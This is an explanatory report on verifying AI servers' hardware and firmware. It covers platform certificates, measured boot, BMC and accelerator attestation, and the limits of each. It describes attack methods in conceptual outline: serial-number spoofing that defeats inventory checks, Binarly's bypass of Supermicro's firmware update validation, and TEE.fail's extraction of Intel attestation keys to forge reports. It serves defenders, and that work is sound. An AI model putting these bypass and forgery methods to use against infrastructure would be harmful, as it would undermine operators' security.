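A signed list of parts would be worthless if a counterfeiter could copy it from a genuine server. *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) explains how the standard prevents this. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) is the industry body that wrote the specifications for TPMs and platform certificates.

The TPM's manufacturer gives each chip a unique key and signs a certificate for that key. The server's manufacturer installs the chip, records the components and signs a platform certificate that refers to that TPM. On delivery, the buyer's software verifies both signatures and confirms that the machine contains the same TPM.

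Diamond and colleagues describe a related method used in Dell's servers. At the factory, Dell creates a private key protected by the server's BMC. The buyer's software sends a challenge that only the holder of this key can answer. If the answer is wrong, the test fails before it compares any parts. If a counterfeiter copied the certificate onto another server, that server would fail the test because it would lack the key.

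The protection begins only when the manufacturer signs the certificate, so if a counterfeit capacitor or a tampered board reached the factory earlier, the server is certified with that part inside. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could also issue false certificates. To check the signatures, the buyer needs the manufacturer's public root certificate and should get it directly from the manufacturer, because a forger could supply the machine with a fake root certificate that matches the forged signatures.

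### Changes by resellers, and bills of materials

Servers often change after they leave the factory. If a reseller adds memory or an integrator fits different network cards, the original certificate no longer matches the hardware. A delta certificate records the changes and refers back to the original. Each later change can have its own delta certificate, so the buyer can follow the machine's history.

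The NSA wants purchase contracts to require delta certificates from every reseller that changes the hardware, but Diamond and colleagues say the machine's owner generally issues these certificates. With Intel's system, an administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel's service regenerates the records. Dell has its own technicians update the list, then signs it again.

Anyone who can sign a delta certificate can make a swapped part look authorized, so an operator should accept these certificates only from named companies and compare every change with an order or repair ticket. Without delta certificates, legitimate repairs can trigger false alarms. If the original certificates covered accelerators and 1,008 accelerators failed burn-in, as in the earlier illustration, every tray with a replacement would show a mismatch until someone updated its record. Staff who see hundreds of harmless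 mismatches will soon start ignoring them.

The list of components in a platform certificate is one form of hardware bill of materials, a record of the physical parts in a product. In 2023, CISA published a framework for what such records should contain. Schiffman and Wiseman say platform certificates already support many of its data fields. They note that the framework leaves the exchange and verification of these records to future guidance.

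A detailed bill of materials is most useful after a problem has been discovered. The file that accompanies Intel's certificates includes batch and lot numbers and information about where parts came from. If a supplier later discovers a counterfeit batch, an operator with such files can find the affected machines without opening thousands to check. The files are much less useful for detecting an implant, since whoever adds one won't record it in them.

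### What NIST's project built and showed

The fullest public trial of these checks is a project that Diamond and colleagues ran at NIST. They started with laptops, then added a Dell PowerEdge server, an HPE ProLiant server and a server with an Intel board. They connected three Seagate hard drives to the Intel machine. The equipment included no accelerators or network switches.

To check a Dell or HPE server, an administrator booted it over the network into a separate operating system prepared for the test. A script then ran the manufacturer's verification tool and collected the result. If the server passed, its parts list went into a central inventory. Each manufacturer's tool produced its list in a different format, so the team had to write software to convert them into one. An operator who buys from several manufacturers would have to do the same.

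The team also checked that the tools could reject a mismatched machine. They gave Intel's software the parts file for a different computer, then a different computer's certificate, and it rejected both. In another test they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the NSA's open-source software led to an alert. These tests imitated a component swap, but nobody replaced a physical part with one designed to escape notice. Diamond and colleagues state that the work was not a red-team exercise, in which specialists play the attacker. The project therefore shows that the method catches ordinary discrepancies, but it is poor evidence of how the method would perform against a skilled attacker.

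The Seagate drives allowed a stronger test. Each held a private key and a certificate from Seagate. Intel's software sent the drive a challenge, and the drive signed it with its key. A forger could copy the serial number from the label but couldn't produce that signature without the key.

### A network card swapped in transit

Suppose a compute tray leaves the factory with a network card whose serial number ends in 417. In a warehouse, someone replaces it with another of the same model, ending in 902. The seals on the crate look intact, and the card passes every burn-in test.

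If the certificate lists the card by serial number, the comparison reveals the swap. Dell's tool reports "Mismatch" and names the component, and a more detailed log lists what the factory installed and what the tool found. The operator then looks for a delta certificate that explains the change. If there is none, the tray should not go into service.

Now suppose the replacement card reports the number ending in 417. The tool compares the reported number with the listed one and reports "Match". The certificate's signature is still valid because nobody has altered the certificate. The machine's identity check also succeeds because the TPM and the BMC are still the originals. Diamond and colleagues did not test this case, but the result follows from how the comparison works.

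| What happened to the network card | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced it with a card that reports its own serial number | Mismatch |
| A reseller replaced it legitimately but issued no delta certificate | Mismatch, a false alarm |
| Someone replaced it with a card that reports the original's serial number | Match |
| Someone altered the original card's firmware or added a chip to it | Match |
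| Someone replaced it, but the certificate never listed network cards | Match |

The results also depend on how much detail the manufacturer recorded. If the certificate gives only the card's maker and model, any card of that model will match, including the one ending in 902. The check may also miss an extra device. Diamond and colleagues write that Dell's tool flags listed components that have been swapped or removed, but they don't mention added ones.

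Some of the inventory data also comes through firmware, which can return false values if someone has altered it, so an operator should verify the firmware before relying on them.

If each card had its own private key, as the Seagate drives did, an operator could detect a card with a copied serial number. HPE's ProLiant Gen12 servers, for example, can already authenticate supported network adapters, storage controllers and power supplies this way, using SPDM, a standard protocol for communicating securely with components.

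### Which AI servers come with certificates?

In 2023, the NSA wrote that most manufacturers of servers, laptops and desktops offered platform certificates. For AI servers, the clearest example is Dell. Its product pages for two AI servers, the XE9780L and the PowerEdge XE9680, list Secured Component Verification, Dell's name for its certificate check.

Neither listing shows that the certificate covers the accelerators. In a 2023 guide, Dell listed the covered parts of its rack servers as the main board, processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards, BMC, TPM and PCIe add-on cards. An accelerator sold as a PCIe card might count, but the eight B300 accelerators in the XE9780L are modules of a different type, which the guide doesn't mention. Coverage may have grown since then, because Dell's *Secured Component Verification (SCV)* page lists release notes for version 2.9.0 that Dell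 updated in September 2026.

HPE has issued platform certificates with ProLiant servers since the tenth generation, according to Schiffman and Wiseman. SiliconANGLE (2023) described them as part of an HPE security service that lets customers check whether anyone tampered with a server between the factory and delivery. HPE's *Do you want to defend applications and data before your server is built?* announces that the related Trusted Supply Chain service now supports the current Gen12 models. None of these sources states that a certificate covers the accelerators.

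Schiffman and Wiseman also give HP Inc., which makes PCs, and Intel as examples. Their list isn't meant to be complete, so Nvidia, Supermicro and Lenovo may offer something comparable even though they aren't on it. A buyer of complete Nvidia racks would have to ask the rack's seller who signs for the trays, and who signs again after the integrator has worked on them.

Coverage of network equipment is less complete. The NSA wrote its guide for servers, laptops and desktops. Dell's 2023 list includes input/output modules for its modular chassis but not standalone switches or optical modules. If the example cluster's certificates covered only the parts on Dell's rack-server list, they would leave out 12,600 switch trays and probably all 100,800 accelerators, which are the most expensive parts of the order.

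For equipment without a certificate, the operator can buy only from authorized sellers and compare the serial numbers on the labels with the manufacturer's shipping record. Before signing the contract, the operator should get a written list of what each certificate covers, because the software may report "Match" for a compute tray without having checked any of its four accelerators.

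## How does attestation show which firmware a server and its management controller are running?

Attestation relies on measurements that the firmware can't change after they are taken, because a version number is only as reliable as the firmware that reports it.

### Measured boot

When a processor starts, it first runs a short program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. Because no update can change this program, it is a suitable root of trust. The program measures the next piece of firmware before running it, and each piece does the same for the next. Engineers call this measured boot.

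The hashes go to a security chip such as a TPM, which combines them in a register. Firmware can't write a value of its choice there. It can only submit a hash, and the chip then works out a new value from the old one:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is the hash function, and "||" joins two numbers end to end. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

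This example uses a toy hash function, H, which squares a number, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose a BMC loads three pieces of firmware, whose contents are represented by the numbers 1234, 5678 and 9012. Their hashes are 337, 692 and 524. The register starts at 000, and joining the first hash to it gives 000337. The square of 337 is 113,569, which leaves a remainder of 908, so the register now holds 908. Joining the second hash to it gives the next input, 908692.

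Now suppose someone changes one byte in the second piece, so that its number becomes 5679.

| Piece of firmware | Genuine: hash | Genuine: register | Altered: hash | Altered: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup code | 337 | 908 | 337 | 908 |
| Core of the operating system | 692 | 168 | 085 | 223 |
| Management software | 524 | 961 | 524 | 530 |

The final value is 530 instead of 961, although the third piece is the same in both cases. The altered code can't undo this, because the chip recorded the code's hash before the code ran, and the code can only add more hashes. With the toy function, an attacker would quickly find an extra piece that brings the register back to 961, since there are fewer than 1,000 possible values. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible values, too many for this search to be practical.

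### From the register to a verdict

The verifier is software on a separate machine. It sends the security chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. Without the challenge, altered firmware could resend an earlier good report. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that a certificate from the vendor shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine device.

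An operator who sees a register value of 530 knows that something is wrong but not which piece is responsible. The machine therefore also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier can detect a false log by recalculating the register value from it. If altered firmware writes 692 in the log instead of 085, the calculation gives 961, which does not match the signed value of 530.

The verifier then compares the hashes with the manufacturer's reference values. The NSA's 2023 guide calls a signed list of these values a Reference Integrity Manifest. The guide still listed such manifests under future technology but told buyers to require them in purchase contracts.

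Every firmware version needs its own reference values. If technicians update the BMCs during commissioning, the values that matched on delivery will no longer match, and two sets will be valid during the update. Settings can also differ between machines for good reasons, so an operator needs to know which measurements cover code and which cover configuration.

When a manufacturer supplies no reference values, an operator can compare machines of the same model. If 25,190 of the example cluster's 25,200 compute trays report one value and ten report another, those ten need a closer look. This comparison would miss a change made to all of them at the factory.

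Operators also need to act on failed checks. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation does nothing for security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. An operator could keep a tray that fails off the main network and send it no model weights. But the group also warns that one bad signal could lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly rejected. If software bugs made 0.1% of the example cluster's 88,200 BMCs fail attestation (an assumed rate), there would be 88 false alarms, far more than the handful of machines a careful attacker might alter.

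Measured boot records what runs but doesn't block anything. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes secured boot, which checks the signature of each stage and blocks firmware that fails. Having both is useful because secured boot may accept an old version with a known flaw, while measured boot shows that the old version is running.

### SP 800-193, DICE, SPDM and Caliptra

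Manufacturers often refer to NIST SP 800-193 when describing these features. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), as the document is titled, covers a platform's firmware as a whole and describes mechanisms to protect it from unauthorized changes, detect changes that happen anyway and recover from them. For example, a signature check on updates protects firmware, and a stored clean copy allows recovery. Attestation mainly helps with detection.

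A server may need more than one root of trust. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* gives the example of a hard disk controller, which has its own processor and firmware and may need its own chain of trust. When a manufacturer says that a server follows SP 800-193, the operator therefore still doesn't know how many of the server's parts that covers.

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a way for even a small chip to prove what it's running without a separate TPM. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret. At startup, fixed hardware combines the secret with the hash of the first piece of firmware, passes the result to that firmware and locks the original secret away until the next restart. The first piece then calculates a secret for the second in the same way. In simplified form:

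next secret = H(current secret || H(next component))

Each piece of firmware derives its signing key from the secret it receives. If someone alters the second piece, it receives a different secret and derives a different key, so it can't sign reports as the genuine version. The first piece can also issue a certificate for the second piece's key that includes the second piece's measurement. The verifier follows this chain of certificates back to the manufacturer.

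DICE and TPMs produce evidence, and SPDM gives devices a standard way to deliver it. Some HPE servers already use SPDM to authenticate components. A server can also use it to request a network card's signed measurements along with its certificates. The NSA expected protocols like SPDM to extend attestation to thousands of internal components, including drives, memory and network cards, and advised buyers to prefer parts that support these protocols.

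Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), its founding companies are AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it is meant for data-center devices such as processors, GPUs and solid-state drives. The CHIPS Alliance specification requires the surrounding chip to submit measurements of its startup code and configuration to Caliptra, which stores them and signs reports using a secret unique to that chip. Software on the chip's main processor passes SPDM requests to Caliptra, as wolfSSL's *Caliptra* explains.

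The original version of Caliptra handled identity and measurement. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) announced a fuller version from Microsoft with cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The newer design also covers firmware updates and recovery, according to the CHIPS Alliance.

Outsiders can look for mistakes in the circuit design and firmware because both are public, but the published design doesn't show whether a factory built a particular chip to match it.

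### Why the BMC needs its own report

The TPM on a server board normally records how the host processors started, so a host report with no discrepancies is not evidence that the firmware on the baseboard management controller (BMC) is genuine.

The BMC is running and reachable over the network as soon as the server has power, before any host firmware runs, and it stays on when the host shuts down, according to the security researcher HD Moore. NVIDIA's security researchers note that it can also change the host's startup settings. Moore reports that researchers have shown that some HPE and Dell BMCs could read and write the host's memory without the operating system detecting it. An altered BMC could therefore interfere with a host that had started correctly.

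The host can also interfere with the BMC. On many servers, software with full control of the host can give the BMC commands without a BMC password. A BMC that was clean on delivery may no longer be clean after an integrator or an earlier customer has used the machine.

Because altered BMC firmware can give false answers, as iLOBleed did, the report has to come from hardware beneath it. In one common arrangement, a separate root-of-trust chip sits between the BMC and the flash memory that holds its firmware, and works as follows:

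1. When power arrives, the chip prevents the BMC from starting.
2. It reads the firmware from the flash memory, checks the signature and computes the hash.
3. If the firmware passes, the chip lets the BMC start. If not, it can restore a clean copy.
4. When the verifier sends a challenge, the chip signs the measurement with its own key.

Other designs build the root of trust into the BMC chip. Cloudflare describes combining newer BMC chips with a security coprocessor to check the BMC firmware's signature before the host's startup firmware loads.

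The signed report may still travel through the BMC, because the root-of-trust chip often has no network connection of its own. Altered BMC firmware can't forge the signature, but it can block the report, so the verifier should treat a missing report as a failure.

The measurement shows only what the BMC loaded when it last started, and a BMC may run for months without restarting. An intruder who takes over the running software without altering the flash memory will not change the measurement. During commissioning and after every firmware update, an operator should cut the power completely, restore it and then request the report.

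Even a restart won't expose all malicious code. Moore found that on one manufacturer's BMCs, an attacker could use a settings file, rather than the firmware, to run code at every startup. The method worked across about four generations of equipment, and a reset didn't remove the code. Attestation that measured only the firmware would have missed it, so buyers should ask whether the measurements include stored settings.

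### The flaws in genuine BMC firmware

Attestation can't show that genuine firmware is secure, and in August 2026 Moore presented a large survey that suggests much BMC firmware isn't.

Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, converted much of the code back into a readable form and looked for flaws. They ran some of the firmware in emulators and tested nine physical servers. Moore reports 123 confirmed findings, of which nine were critical and 14 high-risk. Most can be exploited only with a valid login, but on three vendors' systems he found ways to gain administrator access without credentials.

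Language models did a large share of the work. The project used 38 billion tokens (the fragments of text the models process) in one month, half of them to measure how widespread the flaws were. In one test, eight models examined the same piece of HPE firmware with 12 known issues. All eight found the same six issues, but two others were each found by only one model. Moore's records include 396 failed experiments, and he says most leads were wrong, so people still had to check the models' claims.

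Moore also measured exposure on 130,448 management devices inside corporate networks. An attacker could get into 8.3% of them without a credential before his work, and 29.2% with the new flaws. Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, gives slightly different figures from Moore's conference talk, rising from about 12% to one in three. The devices belonged to customers of runZero, the security company Moore co-founded, so they aren't a random sample of servers. runZero also sells tools for finding exposed devices. Many technical details are still private, but other researchers will be able to check the individual flaws as runZero publishes them.

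Some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, free BMC software that many manufacturers adapt. Kerner says that Intel and Google use it, and that it runs on Supermicro's newest generation of hardware and Nvidia's BlueField data processing units. A mistake in the shared code can affect all of them, though they can also all benefit from a single fix. Moore's company disclosed critical OpenBMC login flaws in September 2026.

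Moore also found that the management bus, the internal connection that a BMC uses to communicate with network cards, power supplies and GPUs, accepts any device without authentication. The BMC requests a description from each part, and flaws in the code that reads the replies could let a malicious part attack the BMC. A counterfeit or second-hand card might therefore do more damage than its function suggests. SPDM can add authentication, but only if both the BMC and the part support it and someone has turned it on.

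Until every flaw is fixed, an operator commissioning a cluster can keep BMCs on a separate network, give each one its own username and password, and turn off IPMI, the older management protocol in which Moore found many of the flaws. The operator should also disable the channel that lets the host control the BMC, unless that channel is needed.

### How researchers got past Supermicro's update check

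BMCs usually check an update's signature before installing it. If the check works, even an intruder with administrator access can't install altered firmware. In January 2025, Supermicro patched a flaw that let someone bypass this check on its BMCs.

Researchers at the security company Binarly then bypassed the patch. Ivanov (2025) also reported a similar flaw in other Supermicro products that could defeat the BMC's root-of-trust feature. The mistakes were in how the BMC decided which parts of the file to check, not in the signature cryptography, so the BMC could accept a file as genuine even though someone had added code. An attacker without administrator access could try to trick an administrator into installing the file, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reported no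 evidence of attacks that used the flaws.

Supermicro released new fixes, and Binarly bypassed those too. Supermicro issued a third round in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the new code and concluded that it fixed the problem and blocked downgrades to the vulnerable versions. Ivanov was still concerned that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys and that, on one of the boards studied, the new checks ran inside the BMC's ordinary operating system. An attacker who already had full control of that BMC might be able to avoid them.

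Supermicro's security page lists a silicon root of trust, signed firmware and SP 800-193 among its product features and standards. Binarly's results show why an operator shouldn't accept such a list as proof. The results also matter for attestation, because a root of trust that relies on the same faulty logic as the update check may approve the same altered file. An operator can ask the manufacturer whether the hardware measures everything in the flash memory, including any part that the signature doesn't cover.

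Ivanov recommends downloading firmware only from the manufacturer's website and comparing the file's hash with the published one before installing it, a simple precaution that would stop a doctored update in many cases.

### Independent reviews and reproducible builds

A matching hash is more useful if someone other than the manufacturer has examined the firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, runs a program for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A manufacturer hires an approved security firm to review a device's firmware, and the firm publishes a short signed report that includes the hash of the version it reviewed. An operator can compare this hash with the one in a server's attestation.

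The Trusted Computing Group also favors shared reviews, because one review can serve every customer and spread the cost. But a review covers only one version, and even a small update changes the hash. Reviewers also miss things, as the uneven results of Moore's eight models suggest. A buyer should check the date and scope of a review, and whether the manufacturer fixed the reported problems.

Even if reviewers read the source code, the compiled file that the server runs may not match it. An intruder in the manufacturer's build system could add code during compilation, and the reference values would match the altered file. Reproducible builds address this: the manufacturer sets up its tools so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, apart from the signature. If an independent firm's copy has a different hash, the difference needs to be explained.

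Reproducing a firmware build requires the source code and the build instructions. OpenBMC's code is public, but manufacturers often add private code to it, so a reviewer may need to work under a confidentiality agreement. A reproducible build also won't reveal malicious code that is already in the source.

Manufacturers that won't share source code can still publish every firmware file they release and record each one in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. This makes it harder to secretly give one customer a special version, although the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that such a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the files.

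### Minimum versions

A verifier can reject firmware that is genuine but too old. The operator chooses the oldest acceptable version for each device and removes the reference values for earlier versions from the approved list. A BMC with the AMI flaw CVE-2024-54085 would then fail attestation.

The operator has to know which firmware versions are vulnerable, and finding out can take some work. After Cloudflare learned of BMC flaws in some of its servers, it checked its firmware with the manufacturer, Quanta, and found that only some versions were vulnerable. It then tested a patch and installed it on the affected machines.

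The device itself should also refuse to install older firmware. Otherwise, an intruder could reinstall a vulnerable version after the acceptance test, as iLOBleed's operators reportedly did. Manufacturers can prevent this with a hardware counter that only increases. But the cluster's operator then can't return to the previous version if an update causes crashes, so it makes sense to test the update on a few racks first.

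DICE helps when the old firmware might already be compromised. Since the updated firmware has a different hash, it gets a new secret and key. An intruder who stole the old version's key can't use it to pretend the update has been installed, as long as the chip's original secret is still safe.

None of this helps with a flaw that has no fix yet. When Moore gave his talk, many of the flaws he found were still unpatched, so operators had no safe version to require for some BMCs. Operators should keep the attestation results from commissioning so that, when a new flaw is discovered, they can find every machine that was running an affected version.

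### Reading the flash memory directly

A technician can also check the firmware without using the server's own software. With the power off, the technician connects a reader to the BMC's flash chip, copies its contents and compares them with the manufacturer's file. Malware such as iLOBleed can't interfere because it isn't running. The technician can also use the copy to check whether the attestation system reports the correct hash.

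Some parts of the memory will differ legitimately, including logs, passwords and network settings. The operator needs the manufacturer's memory map to tell these areas from the code. Reading the chip can also damage the board or affect the warranty, and it won't reveal firmware stored inside a processor.

If each reading takes 15 minutes, reading the firmware directly from all 88,200 BMCs in the example cluster would take 22,050 hours, or about 11 years of work for one person. Reading a random sample of 100 would take 25 hours, but would probably miss tampering limited to a few machines. Direct reading is better reserved for machines that fail attestation, second-hand or repaired equipment, and a small random sample of the rest.

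Reading the memory chip directly would also have failed to show that the first switch F-Secure examined was counterfeit, although a technician who opened the switch to reach the chip might have noticed the extra circuit.

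## How far does attestation reach accelerators and network equipment?

Each compute tray in the example cluster has four accelerators and six network devices, all running their own firmware. A clean report from the tray's BMC does not verify any of these ten devices, so each needs its own signed report. Nvidia's accelerators can produce one, but attestation is less consistent across the rest of the rack.

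### How an Nvidia accelerator proves what it is

Nvidia's accelerators support attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode in which a processor protects a program's data from the machine's own operating system and administrators. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* gives only an outline of the process. A fuller description comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who intercepted the messages between an H100 accelerator and its driver, the host software that operates it. The H100 belongs to the generation before the GB200's Blackwell chips, so some details may have changed. The process works like this:

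1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. At startup, the accelerator checks the signatures on its firmware. It then combines its built-in secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key for signing reports, much as DICE does.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the second key to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a fake.
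4. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The accelerator signs a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration.
6. The verifier reads the driver and startup firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for both and checks the signatures.
7. The verifier compares the records with the reference values. A single mismatch means the accelerator is not in the expected state.

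The example cluster's 100,800 accelerators would produce about 6.5 million records. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the report answers the verifier's challenge, whether the verifier could download each set of reference values and whether the measurements match. The operator shouldn't count a failed download as a pass, but it isn't evidence of tampering either.

Some of the accelerator's firmware comes from the host. Gu and colleagues found that the driver normally includes the firmware for the accelerator's control processor and loads it at startup. An operator should therefore repeat the attestation after every driver update.

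### What a pass establishes

NVIDIA claims that attestation cryptographically proves an accelerator is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware. This is a strong check against counterfeits, because someone who relabels an older card can't make it sign with a newer card's key.

It is harder to say exactly what the 64 records cover. The reference values are hashes, and a hash doesn't reveal what it was computed from. One user of Nvidia's developer forum had worked out most of the steps above and still had to ask, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

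Gu and colleagues ran into the same secrecy. They couldn't tell which of two security processors inside the chip signs the report, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents named the other. They don't think this affects security, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip. They were more concerned about the accelerator's control registers, through which the host reads and changes settings. Confidential mode hides nearly all of them, but 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations still returned a value, and Nvidia has not published what each register does.

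The researchers tested only one of their server's eight accelerators because the server did not support Nvidia's confidential mode on several at once. That mode works only alongside a similar mode on the host processor. Before signing a contract, an operator should ask whether all 72 accelerators in a rack can produce reports in the configuration the cluster will use.

### Verification without Nvidia's servers

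Nvidia offers two ways to check a report. In the first, the operator sends the evidence to a cloud service, which compares it with the reference values and, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, returns a signed result. The title of NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* strongly suggests that the company prefers this method. In the second, the operator's own software makes the comparison, but it still contacts Nvidia for the reference values and the revocation check. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* doesn't describe a fully offline procedure.

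Using another company's verifier may not avoid reliance on Nvidia. Intel's service checks Intel host processors itself but relies on Nvidia's service for the accelerators. Nvidia's service also raises a privacy concern, because Nvidia collects IP addresses and each accelerator's unique identity, and could use them to estimate how many accelerators a site has verified.

Online checks are awkward in the most secure facilities because Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard bans external connections from the network that holds a company's most sensitive models. An operator could do the checks during commissioning, before any model weights arrive, and then disconnect. For later checks, staff could carry in copies of the reference values. The signature protects a copy on a USB drive as well as it protects a download, but a saved revocation list goes out of date. A month-old list would not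 show a certificate that Nvidia revoked last week.

### AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs

AMD's EPYC host processors can sign attestation reports, but that doesn't mean its Instinct accelerators can. AMD also helped found the Caliptra project, but a particular accelerator may not contain a Caliptra root of trust. A buyer should ask AMD whether the exact model has a root of trust and signs reports, where AMD publishes the reference values, and whether the buyer can verify the reports offline.

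Google's TPUs are a different case because Google both designs them and runs them in its own data centers. Customers who rent TPUs never take delivery of the hardware. The Trusted Computing Group points out that collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies. If one company does both jobs, a serial number check can still reassure customers that their work is running on the machine they were promised.

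According to the same article, if a government forces a cloud provider to run altered software, a hash offers customers no meaningful assurance unless independent reviewers or the public can examine the software behind it. The article mentions machines with thousands of TPUs but doesn't describe how a TPU would sign a report.

### Network cards, switches and smaller parts

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), presented at a conference, describes the attestation available for processors, accelerators and network chips as a patchwork. Nvidia's own reference values fit that description. According to a wiki page from the IETF, the main body for internet standards, the public service that distributes these values had entries in April 2025 for accelerator drivers and startup firmware, for the ConnectX-7 network card and for a switch's startup firmware.

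The ConnectX-7 has its own root of trust based on DICE and can report its measurements over SPDM. According to the IETF page, the reference values for one firmware version contain four hashes and a fifth value that Nvidia does not document for this card. The card's reference values also use a different file format from all the others, so the operator's software has to read both formats.

| Part | Own root of trust | Signs a report | Publisher of reference values | Offline verification |
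|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerator | Yes | Yes | Nvidia | Partial: local comparison, online services |
| AMD Instinct accelerator | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google TPU | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Intel or AMD host processor | Yes | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
| Nvidia Grace host processor (GB200) | On the tray; processor not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
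| Switch between accelerators | On the tray; switch chip not checked | Not checked | Nvidia lists a switch, type unclear | Not checked |
| ConnectX-7 network card | Yes | Yes | Nvidia | Not checked |
| BlueField-3 data processing unit | Not checked | Probably: Nvidia documents its measurements | Not checked | Not checked |
| Ethernet or InfiniBand switch | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
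| Optical module | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Power and cooling controllers | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" leaves the question open. The part may well support attestation, and a buyer would have to ask its manufacturer.

If the example cluster used ConnectX-7 cards, an operator could expect reports from 100,800 accelerators and the same number of network cards. The operator would need written confirmation from the manufacturer for the 12,600 switch trays, the 50,400 data processing units and the optical modules.

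When a part can't produce a report, the operator can limit the damage it could do. If the devices at both ends of a link encrypt and authenticate their traffic, an altered optical module can delay or drop data but can't read it or change it unnoticed. The SL5 draft requires such encryption between accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. Power and cooling controllers don't carry model data, but a saboteur could use them to shut down racks, so they should have their own isolated network. Neither measure protects the internal management bus, over which Moore found that a malicious part might attack the BMC.

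### TEE.fail and physical access

A device can check a firmware signature without holding a secret. To sign an attestation report, however, it must hold a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*).

In October 2025, researchers disclosed a way to extract such a key from Intel servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, placed a small device on the connection between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs used secondhand parts and cost less than $1,000. They also had to modify the server's operating system.

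These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way, and the repetitions reveal information. The researchers used them to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports, on a server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a valid report for software that had no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered a key belonging to a program in a protected virtual machine, which is serious but not the same as forging AMD's attestation.

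They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a genuine report from an accelerator in another computer, while their own workload ran without protection. The forged host report let them do this without extracting a key from the accelerator, apparently because the verifier relied on the host to show that the accelerator was in the same machine.

An operator can make this kind of borrowing harder by recording each accelerator's unique identity and tray during commissioning, then challenging all the accelerators at about the same time. A report borrowed from another tray would appear as a duplicate identity, and one from another building as an identity that isn't on the list.

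### Should the makers defend against this?

AMD announces no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks outside the threat model of its protected virtual machines. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists three affected processor generations and also treats such attacks as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, could not repair the memory encryption in current chips.

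Schneier (2025) rejects this defense in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He quotes a news account that says the attack takes three minutes.

Chuang and colleagues observe that manufacturers expect the data-center operator to provide physical security, while many customers use the technology precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. Even experts can assume it protects against more than the manufacturers claim. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model that includes attackers with physical access to the host and possibly its memory, and excludes only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip package, but Intel specifically excludes attacks on the memory connection. A buyer should therefore get the list of excluded attacks in writing.

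TEE.fail is a limited concern for an operator checking its own machines in a guarded building, but it matters more in the weeks before delivery. Someone who intercepted a server could extract its key, remove their equipment and send the server on. The firmware would be genuine and the inventory would match, but the interceptor could later forge attestation reports that appear to come from that server. The researchers did not test the GB200's Grace processors, so their results don't show whether the same method works on them.

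Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors that users know to be in secure locations. An attacker could then use only a key taken from one of those processors. A customer or regulator who receives reports from someone else's building also needs evidence that the building is secure. Aarne proposes linking device reports to tamper-evident cameras and access records.

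### AMD's August 2026 bulletin

On August 11, 2026, AMD published a bulletin, SB-3033, about its Security Processor, the small processor that manages protected virtual machines on its server chips. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), academic researchers reported issues that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the Security Processor under certain conditions. AMD again considers such an attack outside its threat model, but this time it issued fixes.

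Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) adds that rolling the firmware back to a version from before a 2024 security patch could expose the flaw again. The notice covers three generations of the company's server boards. AMD had released the first fixes in November 2025, nine months before the bulletin, but server makers still had to build them into their own firmware. The notice says Supermicro was still testing the updated versions.

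AMD did not issue fixes for TEE.fail or for an earlier physical attack discussed in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The reason may be practical, since a firmware update can block a downgrade but can't redesign the memory encryption in a finished chip. An operator still shouldn't skip an update just because the maker calls the attack out of scope, since a stranger might have physical access to equipment in transit.

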